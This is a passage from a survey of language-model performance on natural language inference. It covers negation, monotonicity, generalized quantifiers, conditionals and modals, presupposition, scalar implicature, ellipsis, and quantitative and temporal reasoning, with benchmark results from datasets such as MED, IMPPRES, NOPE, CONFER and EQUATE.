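By 2026, some fairly small models handled simple negation well. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA", which makes "John visited PlaceA" false but leaves "John visited PlaceB" undetermined. Three scored above 85% on every test. Qwen3-8B scored 98.9% when the prompt contained one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones.

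The other four models scored below 60% when the claim described a different event, which means they often answered "true" or "false" when the correct answer was neither. They may struggle more with neutral labels than with negation.

Doan and colleagues also identified a component of Qwen3-8B's activations that seemed to represent whether the claim was negated. When they replaced it with the same component from another prompt, the model's answer matched the prediction at least 88.1% of the time in every control comparison. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model uses negation to choose its answer, although the component transferred only partially to MNLI pairs.

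The strongest models can follow more complicated rules. *Not What You Meant* (2026) uses scenarios in which the correct conclusion depends on which formal interpretation of negation applies. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every instance correctly. A model that ignored "not" could not do this, although the scenarios are not ordinary NLI pairs.

Models remain sensitive to how a question expresses negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from short premises, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. They compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid".

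| Model | "Incorrect" / "invalid" | "Not correct" / "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |

The wording of the question explains part of the drop. "Is it not correct that Ann will come?" can be understood as a request to agree that Ann will come, and Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. A person might well answer the same way, so a low score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can't draw inferences from negated sentences.

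### Upward and downward monotonicity

Quantifiers can reverse inferences too. A quantifier such as "every" relates two sets, which in "every dog runs" are the set of dogs and the set R of things that run. Suppose that A is a subset of B, as poodles are a subset of dogs.

- "Every B runs" means that B is a subset of R. Since A is a subset of B, it is also a subset of R, so "every A runs" follows. "Every" is downward monotone in this position.
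- "Some A runs" means that A and R have at least one member in common. That member also belongs to B, so "some B runs" follows. "Some" is upward monotone.

A quantifier's direction can differ between its two positions. "Every" is upward monotone in the second, because if every dog runs fast, every dog runs. "No" is downward monotone in both. "Most" is upward monotone in the second position but neither upward nor downward monotone in the first. For example, most dogs may run even if most poodles don't. A downward context inside another downward context is upward, as with double negation.

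In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built MED, a test of 5,382 sentence pairs. Most come from crowd workers, who made a marked part of a sentence more specific. Other workers then judged whether the new sentence followed. All three judges gave the logically correct answer for only 22% of the 15,339 pairs, and the researchers kept pairs from this group. Most of the remaining pairs in MED come from linguistics publications.

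The MED paper tested BERT after training it on MNLI, and again after adding HELP, a set of 36,000 generated examples of monotonicity reasoning, to the training data. MED has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

| Type of pair | Pairs | MNLI only | MNLI + HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All upward | 1,820 | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| All downward | 3,270 | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| Upward, with two downward contexts that cancel out | 240 | 74.2% | 28.7% |
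| Upward, with "or" | 96 | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward, with "or" | 138 | 80.4% | 40.6% |

BERT scored 22.8% on downward pairs, far below chance, so its errors were systematic. The pairs with "or" suggest that it treated shorter hypotheses as entailed and longer ones as not entailed. Valid upward inferences normally shorten a sentence, and valid downward inferences lengthen it. With "or", upward inferences lengthen the sentence instead, as when "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", and downward inferences shorten it. BERT's scores also reversed on these pairs, as they would if it relied on length.

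Training on HELP raised accuracy on downward pairs but lowered it where two downward contexts cancel out. DeBERTa made the same error on double negation after training on MoNLI. Both models had learned to reverse inferences in more cases, but not that a second reversal cancels the first.

Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MNLI's training set, so BERT had little opportunity to learn them there. They also found that BERT gave the same answers when they replaced "few" with "a few", although "few" is downward monotone and "a few" is upward monotone.

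### How quickly can models learn these patterns?

In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a little extra training would fix such failures. A semantic fragment is a small, controlled part of a language for which a program can derive the correct labels. They generated eight fragments, one each for negation, lists joined by "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives, and two for monotonicity. The logic tests used names of people and places that did not appear in the training examples for those tests.

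| Training data for BERT | Six logic fragments | Two monotonicity fragments |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| SNLI, MNLI and up to 3,000 examples from the fragment | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The extra training took minutes and lowered BERT's MNLI score by an average of only 1.3 points. BERT could therefore represent these distinctions but had not learned them from the standard datasets.

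The results don't show that BERT had learned monotonicity in general, because the monotonicity fragments use a simple grammar and 119 words, and their training and test sentences come from the same generator. BERT trained on HELP reached only 71.6% overall on MED, whose sentences are more varied. The fragments also contain some artefacts, since a hypothesis-only model trained on them scored 49.3% on logic and 56.7% on monotonicity, while always giving the most common label would score about 34%.

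### Beyond "all" and "some"

Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) point out that TaxiNLI's quantifier category covers only universal and existential quantifiers, such as "all" and "some". *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, their paper, studies a wider range, which they define by comparing sets. "Most A are B", for example, means that more members of A are in B than outside it.

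They searched for 11 types of quantifier and found at least one in about 10% of the hypotheses in standard NLI datasets. RoBERTa scored 85.5% on these examples, slightly below its overall score of 87.3%. It did worse on "most" (80.9%) and "few" (78.3%), but there were only 78 and 46 examples of these. The search also recorded only whether a pattern was present, and one of their examples of a fraction is "20/20 vision", which doesn't require reasoning about quantities.

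Cui and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, GQNLI. They started with 100 pairs on which RoBERTa was wrong or unsure, then swapped words other than quantifiers to make 300. The best model they tested, a version of DeBERTa, scored 48.0%, where chance is 33%. Scores are low partly because they chose examples that were hard for RoBERTa, but models with other architectures and more training data also did badly.

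One DeBERTa model correctly labelled a pair as a contradiction when the premise said two-thirds of the children wear red tops and the hypothesis said 80–90% of them don't. It got the pair wrong when other colours replaced the red and green in it. Combining quantifiers with negation was especially hard, as *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) also found.

These quantifier scores are for models from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show whether the leading systems of late 2026 still confuse "few" with "a few". Recent results on "must", "might" and "probably" are indirect evidence, because in standard theories "must" means that something is true in every possibility under consideration, and "might" means that it is true in some. But a model could understand "some" and still make mistakes with "might".

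### Which conditional inferences are valid?

Take the premise "If the ferry is late, Omar will miss the wedding." Adding a second premise gives four classic patterns.

| Pattern | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The ferry is late. | Omar will miss the wedding. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Omar will not miss the wedding. | The ferry is not late. | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The ferry is not late. | Omar will not miss the wedding. | No |
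| Affirming the consequent | Omar will miss the wedding. | The ferry is late. | No |

The last two conclusions are neutral because Omar might miss the wedding for another reason. HANS tests only a simpler mistake, treating the "if" clause as if the speaker had asserted it. A test of all four patterns also needs to prevent models from using the word "not" to guess the answer. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) does this by also using rules with a negative second half, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is not pink".

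Introductory logic usually translates "if p, then q" as the material conditional, which is false only when p holds and q doesn't. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) explain why this is a poor account of ordinary "if". Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will flip a fair coin. The probability that it will land heads if flipped is 50%. But the material conditional is true if nobody flips the coin or it lands heads, so its probability is 90% + 5% = 95%.

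A more popular theory than the material conditional is that "if p, then q" means q is true in all the relevant possibilities where p is true. Which labels are correct depends on the theory. The material conditional would let us infer "If the match is struck and wet, it will light" from "If the match is struck, it will light". People reject this inference, and Holliday and colleagues found that language models mostly reject it too.

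MED treats conditionals as downward contexts and labels some inferences that narrow the condition as entailment. One example adds "in the field" to "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic". BERT scored 15.8% on the 120 downward pairs with conditionals. Most of these errors may be real, since crowd workers had checked many of MED's labels, but rejecting an inference that narrows the condition is not always a mistake.

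### Conditionals and modals in language models

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 language models by asking whether one could infer a conclusion from given premises. Each inference pattern had 20 ordinary examples, and most also had versions with nonsense words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that models couldn't rely on world knowledge. Guessing would score 50% on the patterns whose validity is uncontroversial.

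| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |

Even the best models made basic errors with modals. Almost all accepted the inference from "the keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs" to "they might be both upstairs and downstairs".

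The models also applied modus tollens where it fails. Suppose we know only that Fido is either inside or outside. Then if he is not inside, he must be outside. It is not true that he must be outside, because he might be inside. But it doesn't follow from these two premises that he is inside. Many models accepted inferences of this form when the second premise used "not must", yet several of them rejected the inferences when it used "might not". These same models agreed that "might not" entails "not must", so their answers were inconsistent whichever theory of modals is right.

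For controversial patterns like this one, Holliday and colleagues compared models' answers with judgements reported by experts and did not run their own tests on people. The inconsistency doesn't depend on those judgements.

Two years later, models still make errors with modals, at least when they answer without reasoning step by step. On Hasan and colleagues' questions without negation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of valid inferences but correctly rejected only 64.8% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.2% and 87.0%, and Gemma 4 31B scored about 98% on both. The invalid inferences include inferring "probably both" from "probably A" and "probably B". None involves "if", so these scores don't measure whether the models still affirm the consequent or deny the antecedent.

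People don't always treat those two patterns as mistakes either, because they often hear "if" as "if and only if", which makes both valid. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money.

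Morosi and colleagues expected people to answer "no" when asked whether Paul got €50, and people did generally add such unstated meanings. The models usually got the literal meaning of conditionals right but often missed these additions, and models designed for reasoning did no better than others. In strict logic, however, we can't tell whether Paul got the money, and most NLI test sets would label the pair neutral. A model that answers "undetermined" would therefore fail Morosi and colleagues' test but pass an ordinary test of conditionals.

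## How do models handle presupposition, implicature and ellipsis?

People who conclude that Paul got no money for the unmowed lawn go beyond the literal meaning of what Mary said. Presupposition and implicature also convey things that a speaker doesn't state, and in ellipsis the reader has to supply missing words. Careful readers can disagree about the label in such cases, so test writers have to decide which reading to count as correct.

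### What survives "not", a question and "if"

"Martin has stopped drinking" tells us that Martin doesn't drink now. It also presupposes that he used to drink.

| Premise | "Martin used to drink" | "Martin doesn't drink now" |
|---|---|---|
| Martin has stopped drinking. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Martin hasn't stopped drinking. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Has Martin stopped drinking? | Entailment | Neutral |
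| If Martin has stopped drinking, his doctor will be pleased. | Entailment | Neutral |

Negation, questions and "if" cancel an ordinary entailment but usually leave a presupposition in place. Linguists say that the presupposition projects.

Change-of-state verbs such as "stop" presuppose that the earlier state held. Factive verbs such as "realise" and "regret" presuppose that the clause after them is true. "John didn't realise he was late" presupposes that John was late, but "John didn't think he was late" does not. Other presupposition triggers include "again", "only" and possessives such as "Jo's cat".

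A speaker can cancel a presupposition, as in "Martin hasn't stopped drinking, because he never drank." If a presupposition is new to listeners, they usually accept it, which linguists call accommodation. An NLI model has to do this too, because the premise is its only source of information about Martin.

### Presupposition in IMPPRES

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models trained on MNLI draw these inferences. It introduces IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 sentence pairs. A program generated the pairs by filling linguists' templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words marked with their grammatical features. The sentences are mostly grammatical but sometimes odd, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

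For each trigger sentence, such as "Jo's cat yawned", the program also makes a negated version, a question, a version with "it's possible that" and one with "if". It pairs each of the five sentences with three hypotheses: "Jo has a cat" (entailment), "Jo doesn't have a cat" (contradiction) and "Amy has a cat" (neutral).

A model that ignored negation would also predict that "Jo's cat didn't yawn" entails "Jo has a cat". Jeretič and colleagues therefore count an answer as projection only if the model both recognises that the negation, question or "if" cancels the ordinary entailment and infers the presupposition from the plain sentence.

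BERT always inferred the presuppositions of "only", of possessives, and of sentences like "It is Jo who sang", which presupposes that someone sang. It almost never inferred presuppositions about number. For example, "Both flowers that bloomed died" presupposes that exactly two flowers bloomed. The word "exactly" may have caused these failures, since MNLI's workers may have used it mostly in neutral hypotheses. BERT was also unreliable on several other triggers, including change-of-state verbs, but it did well on LoNLI's presupposition templates.

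On examples that passed both checks, BERT recognised at least 80% of projected presuppositions, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, recognised at least 90%. A trigger usually keeps its presupposition wherever it appears in a sentence, so a model may be able to recognise the presupposition without analysing the sentence's structure. No model was reliably better than chance on neutral hypotheses like "Amy has a cat", which is a reason to doubt that the models fully identified what the sentences presuppose.

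BERT probably learned little about presupposition or implicature from MNLI. Three experts looked for both in 200 MNLI pairs, and at least two of them agreed on only eight presuppositions and three implicatures. Only one of these eleven was of a type that IMPPRES tests.

### Natural text and human judgements

Real text has more exceptions than templates do. For *NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021), linguists collected 1,279 passages covering ten types of presupposition trigger from a large corpus of American English, keeping the two preceding sentences as context. They wrote out each presupposition and made a version of the trigger sentence with negation added or removed. Five crowd workers then rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 100.

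The researchers converted these ratings into the three NLI labels. They set each worker's cut-offs using MNLI pairs with known labels. On average, a rating had to exceed 93.5 to count as entailment. The table shows, for some of the triggers, how often negating a sentence changed the majority label.

| Trigger | Label stays the same | Entailment is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Before", "after" and similar words | 96.0% | 2.4% |
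| "Both" and similar words | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Verbs such as "begin" and "finish" | 74.8% | 11.5% |
| Other change-of-state verbs, such as "melt" | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| Verbs followed by a clause, such as "know" and "think" | 31.3% | 62.7% |

The last group deliberately includes verbs such as "think" and "say", so 62.7% is not an estimate for factive verbs. For change-of-state verbs, the wording sometimes weakens the presupposition. For example, someone who is already crying softly can still burst into tears. People inferred from "Brother S burst into tears" that he hadn't been crying before, but were less sure when they read that he didn't burst into tears.

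Parrish and colleagues tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa after training them on MNLI, SNLI, ANLI and FEVER. When people inferred the presupposition from both a sentence and its negation, the models were right about 90% of the time. When people no longer inferred it from the negation, the models were right on only 32–33% of the negated sentences. The models had mostly learned to infer presuppositions, but not to recognize when negation cancels them.

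Word overlap explains only part of RoBERTa's and DeBERTa's performance. When 200 hypotheses were changed slightly to make them false or uncertain, for example from "two sides of town" to "three sides of town", both models did somewhat worse, but still much better than simpler models.

### When the presupposition follows "if"

IMPPRES puts its triggers in the "if" clause, and NOPE leaves out conditionals. A trigger in the main clause is harder to interpret. "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" doesn't presuppose that Guy has a daughter. But on hearing "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport", most people infer that John has a sister.

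*Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFER, a dataset of 18,000 pairs covering five relations between the "if" clause and the presupposition. GPT-3.5 wrote the conditionals from linguists' templates, and a linguist checked and labelled them. The table gives recall (roughly, the percentage of correct labels) on the sentences with possessives. RoBERTa had been trained on MNLI but not on CONFER, and GPT-4o was given no solved examples.

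| The "if" clause | Example | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the presupposition | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party. | 49 | 66 |
| Entails it | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald. | 43 | 72 |
| Follows from it | If John has children, he'll bring his four-year-old daughter to the party. | 47 | 72 |
| Makes it likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | 71 | 52 |
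| Has nothing to do with it | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport. | 85 | 54 |

The presupposition is usually neutral in the first three rows and entailed in the last. RoBERTa often answers "entailment" when the label is neutral, whereas GPT-4o does worst when the label is entailment.

The prompt's instruction to choose entailment only if the hypothesis "must always be true" may explain some of GPT-4o's errors. Several formal theories predict that the sentence about Toronto presupposes only that *if* John flies there, he has a sister. On that view, "neutral" is correct. Linguists call the gap between this prediction and people's stronger inference that John has a sister the proviso problem, and they have not agreed on a solution.

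Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, scored models against both human and theory-based labels. For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the human label for "Theo has a wife" is entailment and the theory-based label is neutral. On 900 such pairs, RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored 100% against the human labels and 0% against the theory-based ones. But all of these human labels are entailment, so a program that always answered "entailment" would get the same scores.

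The altered pairs are more informative. One premise becomes "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit", which gives no reason to think that Matt owns a wetsuit. Without training on CONFER, the models correctly chose "neutral" for only 24–52% of the pairs altered this way. They may therefore have answered many of the original pairs correctly by recognising a familiar pattern.

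Collecting people's ratings avoids choosing between the two labels. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 120 people and four models rated, from 0 to 7, how likely the presupposition was in 90 conditionals. People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". GPT-5 rated both this sentence and the one about a scuba diver 6, and on average it rated the irrelevant cases higher.

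The ratings don't show that GPT-5 misunderstood the sentences. Scuba divers are more likely than coffee drinkers to own wetsuits, so the ratings reflect world knowledge as well as presupposition. A listener who trusts the speaker could reasonably conclude that both Jack the diver and Sara have a wetsuit.

### Why "some" can mean "not all"

"Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it. A listener reasons that a cooperative speaker who knew Jo had eaten it all would have said so. This is a scalar implicature, in which choosing a weaker word suggests that a stronger one would be false. In the same way, "or" suggests "not both", and "good" suggests "not excellent".

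After saying "Jo ate some of it", a speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction, so "not all" isn't part of the literal meaning of "some". IMPPRES therefore gives each pair a logical label, based on the literal meaning, and a pragmatic label, which includes the implicature.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | Neutral | Entailment |
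| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo ate all of the cake. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate some of the cake. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate none of the cake. | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The last row is a control. A model that gets it wrong may not have learned what "all" and "none" mean, so its other answers are weak evidence of how it handles implicature. BERT got nearly all the controls right. On the remaining "some" and "all" pairs, 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic labels, 36% matched the logical ones and 9% matched neither. The proportions varied with sentence order and negation, so BERT wasn't consistently using either reading.

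BERT did worse on other words, treating "or" and "and" as synonyms, and "good" and "excellent" as synonyms. A model can't work out the implicature without knowing which word is stronger. Further training on IMPPRES improved BERT's performance only slightly on LoNLI's implicature templates.

Implicatures also vary in strength. People infer "not all" from "some" more readily than they infer "not hot" from "warm", so results for "some" may not apply to other words. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 word pairs. Asking the models for an answer gave quite different results from comparing the probabilities they assigned to two sentences. Some Qwen2 models got almost everything right when asked to choose between two numbered sentences, but the pragmatic sentence was always number 1, so a preference for the first option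 would produce the same result.

### Recognising an implicature and dropping it

Larger models can match people at inferring "not all" from "some". Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, took sentences such as "Some places nail them for tax" from recorded telephone calls and asked models and people whether it was true that not all places do so. Gemma 3 27B and the human participants both scored 100%.

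But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 100% when the researchers removed the original sentence from the prompt. Most claims of the form "not all places do this" are true anyway. Like the hypothesis-only test, this control shows that a model can get a perfect score from the hypothesis alone.

A model gives better evidence of understanding if it drops the implicature when the speaker cancels it, here with "I think they all do that now." Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested this with several kinds of implicature. In one phone call, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker plays golf near home, until the speaker adds that the house is taking up time. In natural conversations like this, the best model recognised the implicature and then became less confident in it on 40% of items, while people did so on 72%.

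### How reasoning changes the answer

Models that reason before answering often settle on the literal reading. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. They varied only how much each model reasoned. The table gives the percentage-point change in pragmatic answers between the least and the most reasoning.

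| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 |

Of 40 open models, 30 gave significantly fewer pragmatic answers for "some", "or" or both. Claude gave more for "or", but the increase was not statistically significant, and its answers moved in the opposite direction when the researchers offered three choices instead of yes or no.

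Kou and colleagues also interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it immediately answer questions about "some". It gave the pragmatic answer 36% of the time before any reasoning, 52% after the first 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and 1% at the end. The model had often drawn the inference and then rejected it, but someone who saw only the final answers could conclude that it was unable to draw the inference.

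More reasoning would therefore look like a loss of ability on a test with pragmatic labels and an improvement on one with logical labels. With more reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on presuppositions rose by 22.2 points on IMPPRES and 9.9 on NOPE, so reasoning didn't make it worse at unstated meaning in general.

### Recovering words that aren't there

A reader understands "Hugh is a lecturer and Nancy is too" by matching Nancy with Hugh and taking the missing words from the first half, which gives "Nancy is a lecturer". If an NLI test uses that sentence as the hypothesis, all its words appear in the premise, so the lexical overlap heuristic also gives the right label, entailment. The test therefore also needs the premise "Hugh is a lecturer but Nancy isn't", which has the same overlap but contradicts the hypothesis.

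Some cases have two readings. *Ellipsis and Higher-Order Unification*, a 1991 paper by Dalrymple, Shieber and Pereira, discusses "Dan likes his wife, and George does too". If "his" refers to Dan, the first half means:

likes(Dan, wife-of(Dan))

To interpret the second half, we need a property that George shares with Dan. Replacing only the first "Dan" with x gives likes(x, wife-of(Dan)), which linguists call the strict reading, where George likes Dan's wife. Replacing both gives likes(x, wife-of(x)), the sloppy reading, where George likes his own wife.

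| Hypothesis | Strict reading | Sloppy reading |
|---|---|---|
| George likes Dan's wife. | Entailment | Neutral |
| George likes his own wife. | Neutral | Entailment |
| George likes somebody's wife. | Entailment | Entailment |

Only the last hypothesis has the same label on both readings. *Sloppy Identity* points out that people may prefer one reading and that other features of a sentence can rule out a reading, so some examples have a single reasonable label.

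Where a taxonomy puts ellipsis affects what a wrong answer seems to mean:

- **Syntax.** GLUE and TaxiNLI put ellipsis here. This suits Hugh and Nancy, where copying words is enough. A wrong answer suggests that the model misread the structure.
- **Semantics.** Copying "likes his wife" doesn't settle whose wife George likes. Treating ellipsis as part of meaning, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, makes it natural to give each reading its own label.
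- **Pragmatics.** Joshi and colleagues put ellipsis here when they compared earlier schemes. In an example from *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), most employees "can imagine no other leader", and the reader has to work out from context that this means no leader other than Mark. A wrong answer may come from misjudging what the writer meant.

### Few tests of ellipsis

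Few NLI test sets focus on ellipsis. FraCaS and GLUE's diagnostic set include some examples, but recent scores on these are hard to find, so we know little about how well the leading systems of late 2026 handle ellipsis in NLI.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than natural language inference. *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering* (2019) turned "so does Mary" into the question "What does Mary do?" and had models find the answer in the preceding text. The best F1 score for resolving missing verb phrases rose from 72.9 to 78.7.

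*Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?* (Zhang and Bos, 2025) tested models that translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Gemma 2 9B scored 96.3 out of 100 on ordinary sentences and 78.1 on 120 sentences with ellipsis. Adding 600 generated examples to its training data raised the ellipsis score to 89.2.

Ellipsis caused few of the errors. The best model failed to copy the missing material in only three of the 120 cases. More often, it misjudged how clauses were related or how tense and negation interact. Negation appears in the shortened part of 71 sentences. A low score in an ellipsis category may therefore largely reflect these other difficulties. The copying was also fairly easy, since 81% of the texts contain only one verb phrase that could fill the gap. However, Zhang and Bos mention a 2023 study by Hardt that found that large language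 models have difficulty with ellipsis.

### Can a test count only one reading as correct?

A fixed label is reasonable when people rarely disagree. Almost everyone infers from "both protagonists" that there are two, whether or not the sentence is negative. Fixed labels also take little work to produce and make results easier to compare. They work badly for "some", because a model that consistently takes it literally fails every pragmatic item.

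A test could also state the intended reading in the prompt, by asking either what must be true if the premise is true or what an ordinary listener would conclude. The labels must then match the question, and it is doubtful that CONFER's would. Models may also fail to follow the instruction. On one set of "some" and "or" questions, Kou and colleagues found that adding an instruction about the task raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic accuracy only from 1.2% to 3.5%. Even a model that follows such instructions may choose a different reading when a user gives none.

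Collecting many people's judgements is the best way to test whether a model understands text as people do, because it records how much they disagree. A handful of people is not enough. If 60% of readers take "some" to mean "not all", the majority of five randomly chosen readers will reject that reading about 32% of the time. NOPE has five ratings per item, and converting them into a single label discards most of the information about disagreement.

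For scalar implicature, scoring answers against both readings, as IMPPRES does, avoids most of these problems. The control pairs have the same label under either reading, so a wrong answer on them is a real error. On the other pairs, the share of answers that fit each reading shows whether a model follows one consistently, without counting either reading as a mistake.

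## How do models handle world knowledge, space, time and number?

Even when readers agree on what a sentence conveys, they may need outside facts to label a pair. Almost every inference uses some outside knowledge, since even replacing "dog" with "animal" requires knowing what dogs are. This makes "world knowledge" hard to define as a category.

### Four kinds of knowledge

| Kind | Premise | Hypothesis | What the reader has to know |
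|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | The director resigned. | The director gave up the job. | What "resign" means |
| Class membership | Ada bought a cello. | Ada bought a musical instrument. | A cello is a musical instrument. |
| Fact about a named thing | Ines works in Porto. | Ines works in Portugal. | Porto is in Portugal. |
| Plausibility | Tom dropped a wine glass on the stone floor. | The glass broke. | Dropped wine glasses usually break. |

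The boundary between world knowledge and word meaning is unclear. Someone who doesn't know that a cello is an instrument arguably doesn't know the word "cello". GLUE puts the relation between more and less general words under word meaning, while TaxiNLI puts class membership in its knowledge group. Plausibility can also change the label. Many readers would accept that the glass broke, but a strict reader would choose neutral.

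Annotators may also differ on which facts are too obvious to record, which would help explain why the two ANLI experts agreed so little on the facts tag. The proofs that LoBue and Yates wrote used an average of two facts per pair, so annotators often have more than one to record.

Number, time and space have clearer boundaries than world knowledge, so researchers have built separate tests for them. These tests still involve world knowledge, such as the fact that people aged 16 and 17 are teenagers.

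### Numbers and matching words

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) combines five test sets that involve quantities. Three use real text, one is the number test from Naik and colleagues' stress tests, and one is made from arithmetic problems. In one arithmetic pair, the premise is that Gary has 73 dollars and spends 55 on a pet snake, and the hypothesis is that he has 18 dollars left. Changing the 18 makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

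They tested nine published models trained on MNLI, including BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model. They also wrote a program, Q-REAS, that extracts the quantities and searches for an equation that gives the number in the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Pairs | Source | Always the most common label | BERT | GPT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | RTE challenges | 57.8 | 57.2 | 68.1 | 56.6 |
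| NewsNLI | 968 | CNN articles and summaries | 50.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 61.1 |
| RedditNLI | 250 | Economics headlines | 58.4 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Stress test | 7,500 | Algebra problems | 33.3 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | 722 | Arithmetic problems | 50.0 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 71.5 |

BERT and GPT did well only on some of the real text, where a model can often choose the right label by matching the words around a number and ignoring the number. To test whether models do this, Ravichander and colleagues took entailed NewsNLI pairs and changed a quantity in the hypothesis, so that a premise reporting 79 deaths, for example, was paired with a hypothesis reporting 80. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 51.2% on the 218 altered pairs, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.4% to 98.1%.

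However, GPT often reacted to the changed numbers without recognising a contradiction. Of its errors on the altered pairs, 42.7% were "neutral" answers, which are defensible if the two sentences might describe different crashes. If the rest were "entailment", GPT accepted only about 28% of the altered hypotheses. Its 50% score on the arithmetic problems is clearer evidence that it couldn't calculate.

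Q-REAS has the opposite weakness, since it can wrongly match the "two people" injured in an attack with the "two people" who carried it out because the number and unit are the same. All of these systems date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what models can calculate in late 2026.

### Time and typical durations

*Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference* (Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues, 2020) recasts four existing datasets on the duration and order of events into five NLI datasets with more than a million pairs. For example, given "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left", a program produces the hypothesis that the waiting started before the leaving started.

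For duration, the program uses a range around the recorded answer. If an event lasted minutes, "longer than a second" and "shorter than an hour" are entailed, but "shorter than a second" and "longer than an hour" are not. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, after training on MNLI or on the new datasets.

| Dataset | Always the most common label | Trained on MNLI | Trained on the dataset, hypothesis only | Trained on the dataset, both texts |
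|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS-Time, duration | 50.0 | 50.3 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| UDS-Time, order | 54.5 | 55.0 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| TempEval3, order | 54.6 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| TimeBank-Dense, order | 50.5 | 51.0 | 68.8 | 94.6 |
| RED, order | 52.5 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 80.6 |

The MNLI model scores within half a point of a baseline that always gives one fixed answer on all five datasets, so it may have given the same answer almost every time. It may lack the ability the datasets test, or the odd wording of the hypotheses may have lowered its scores.

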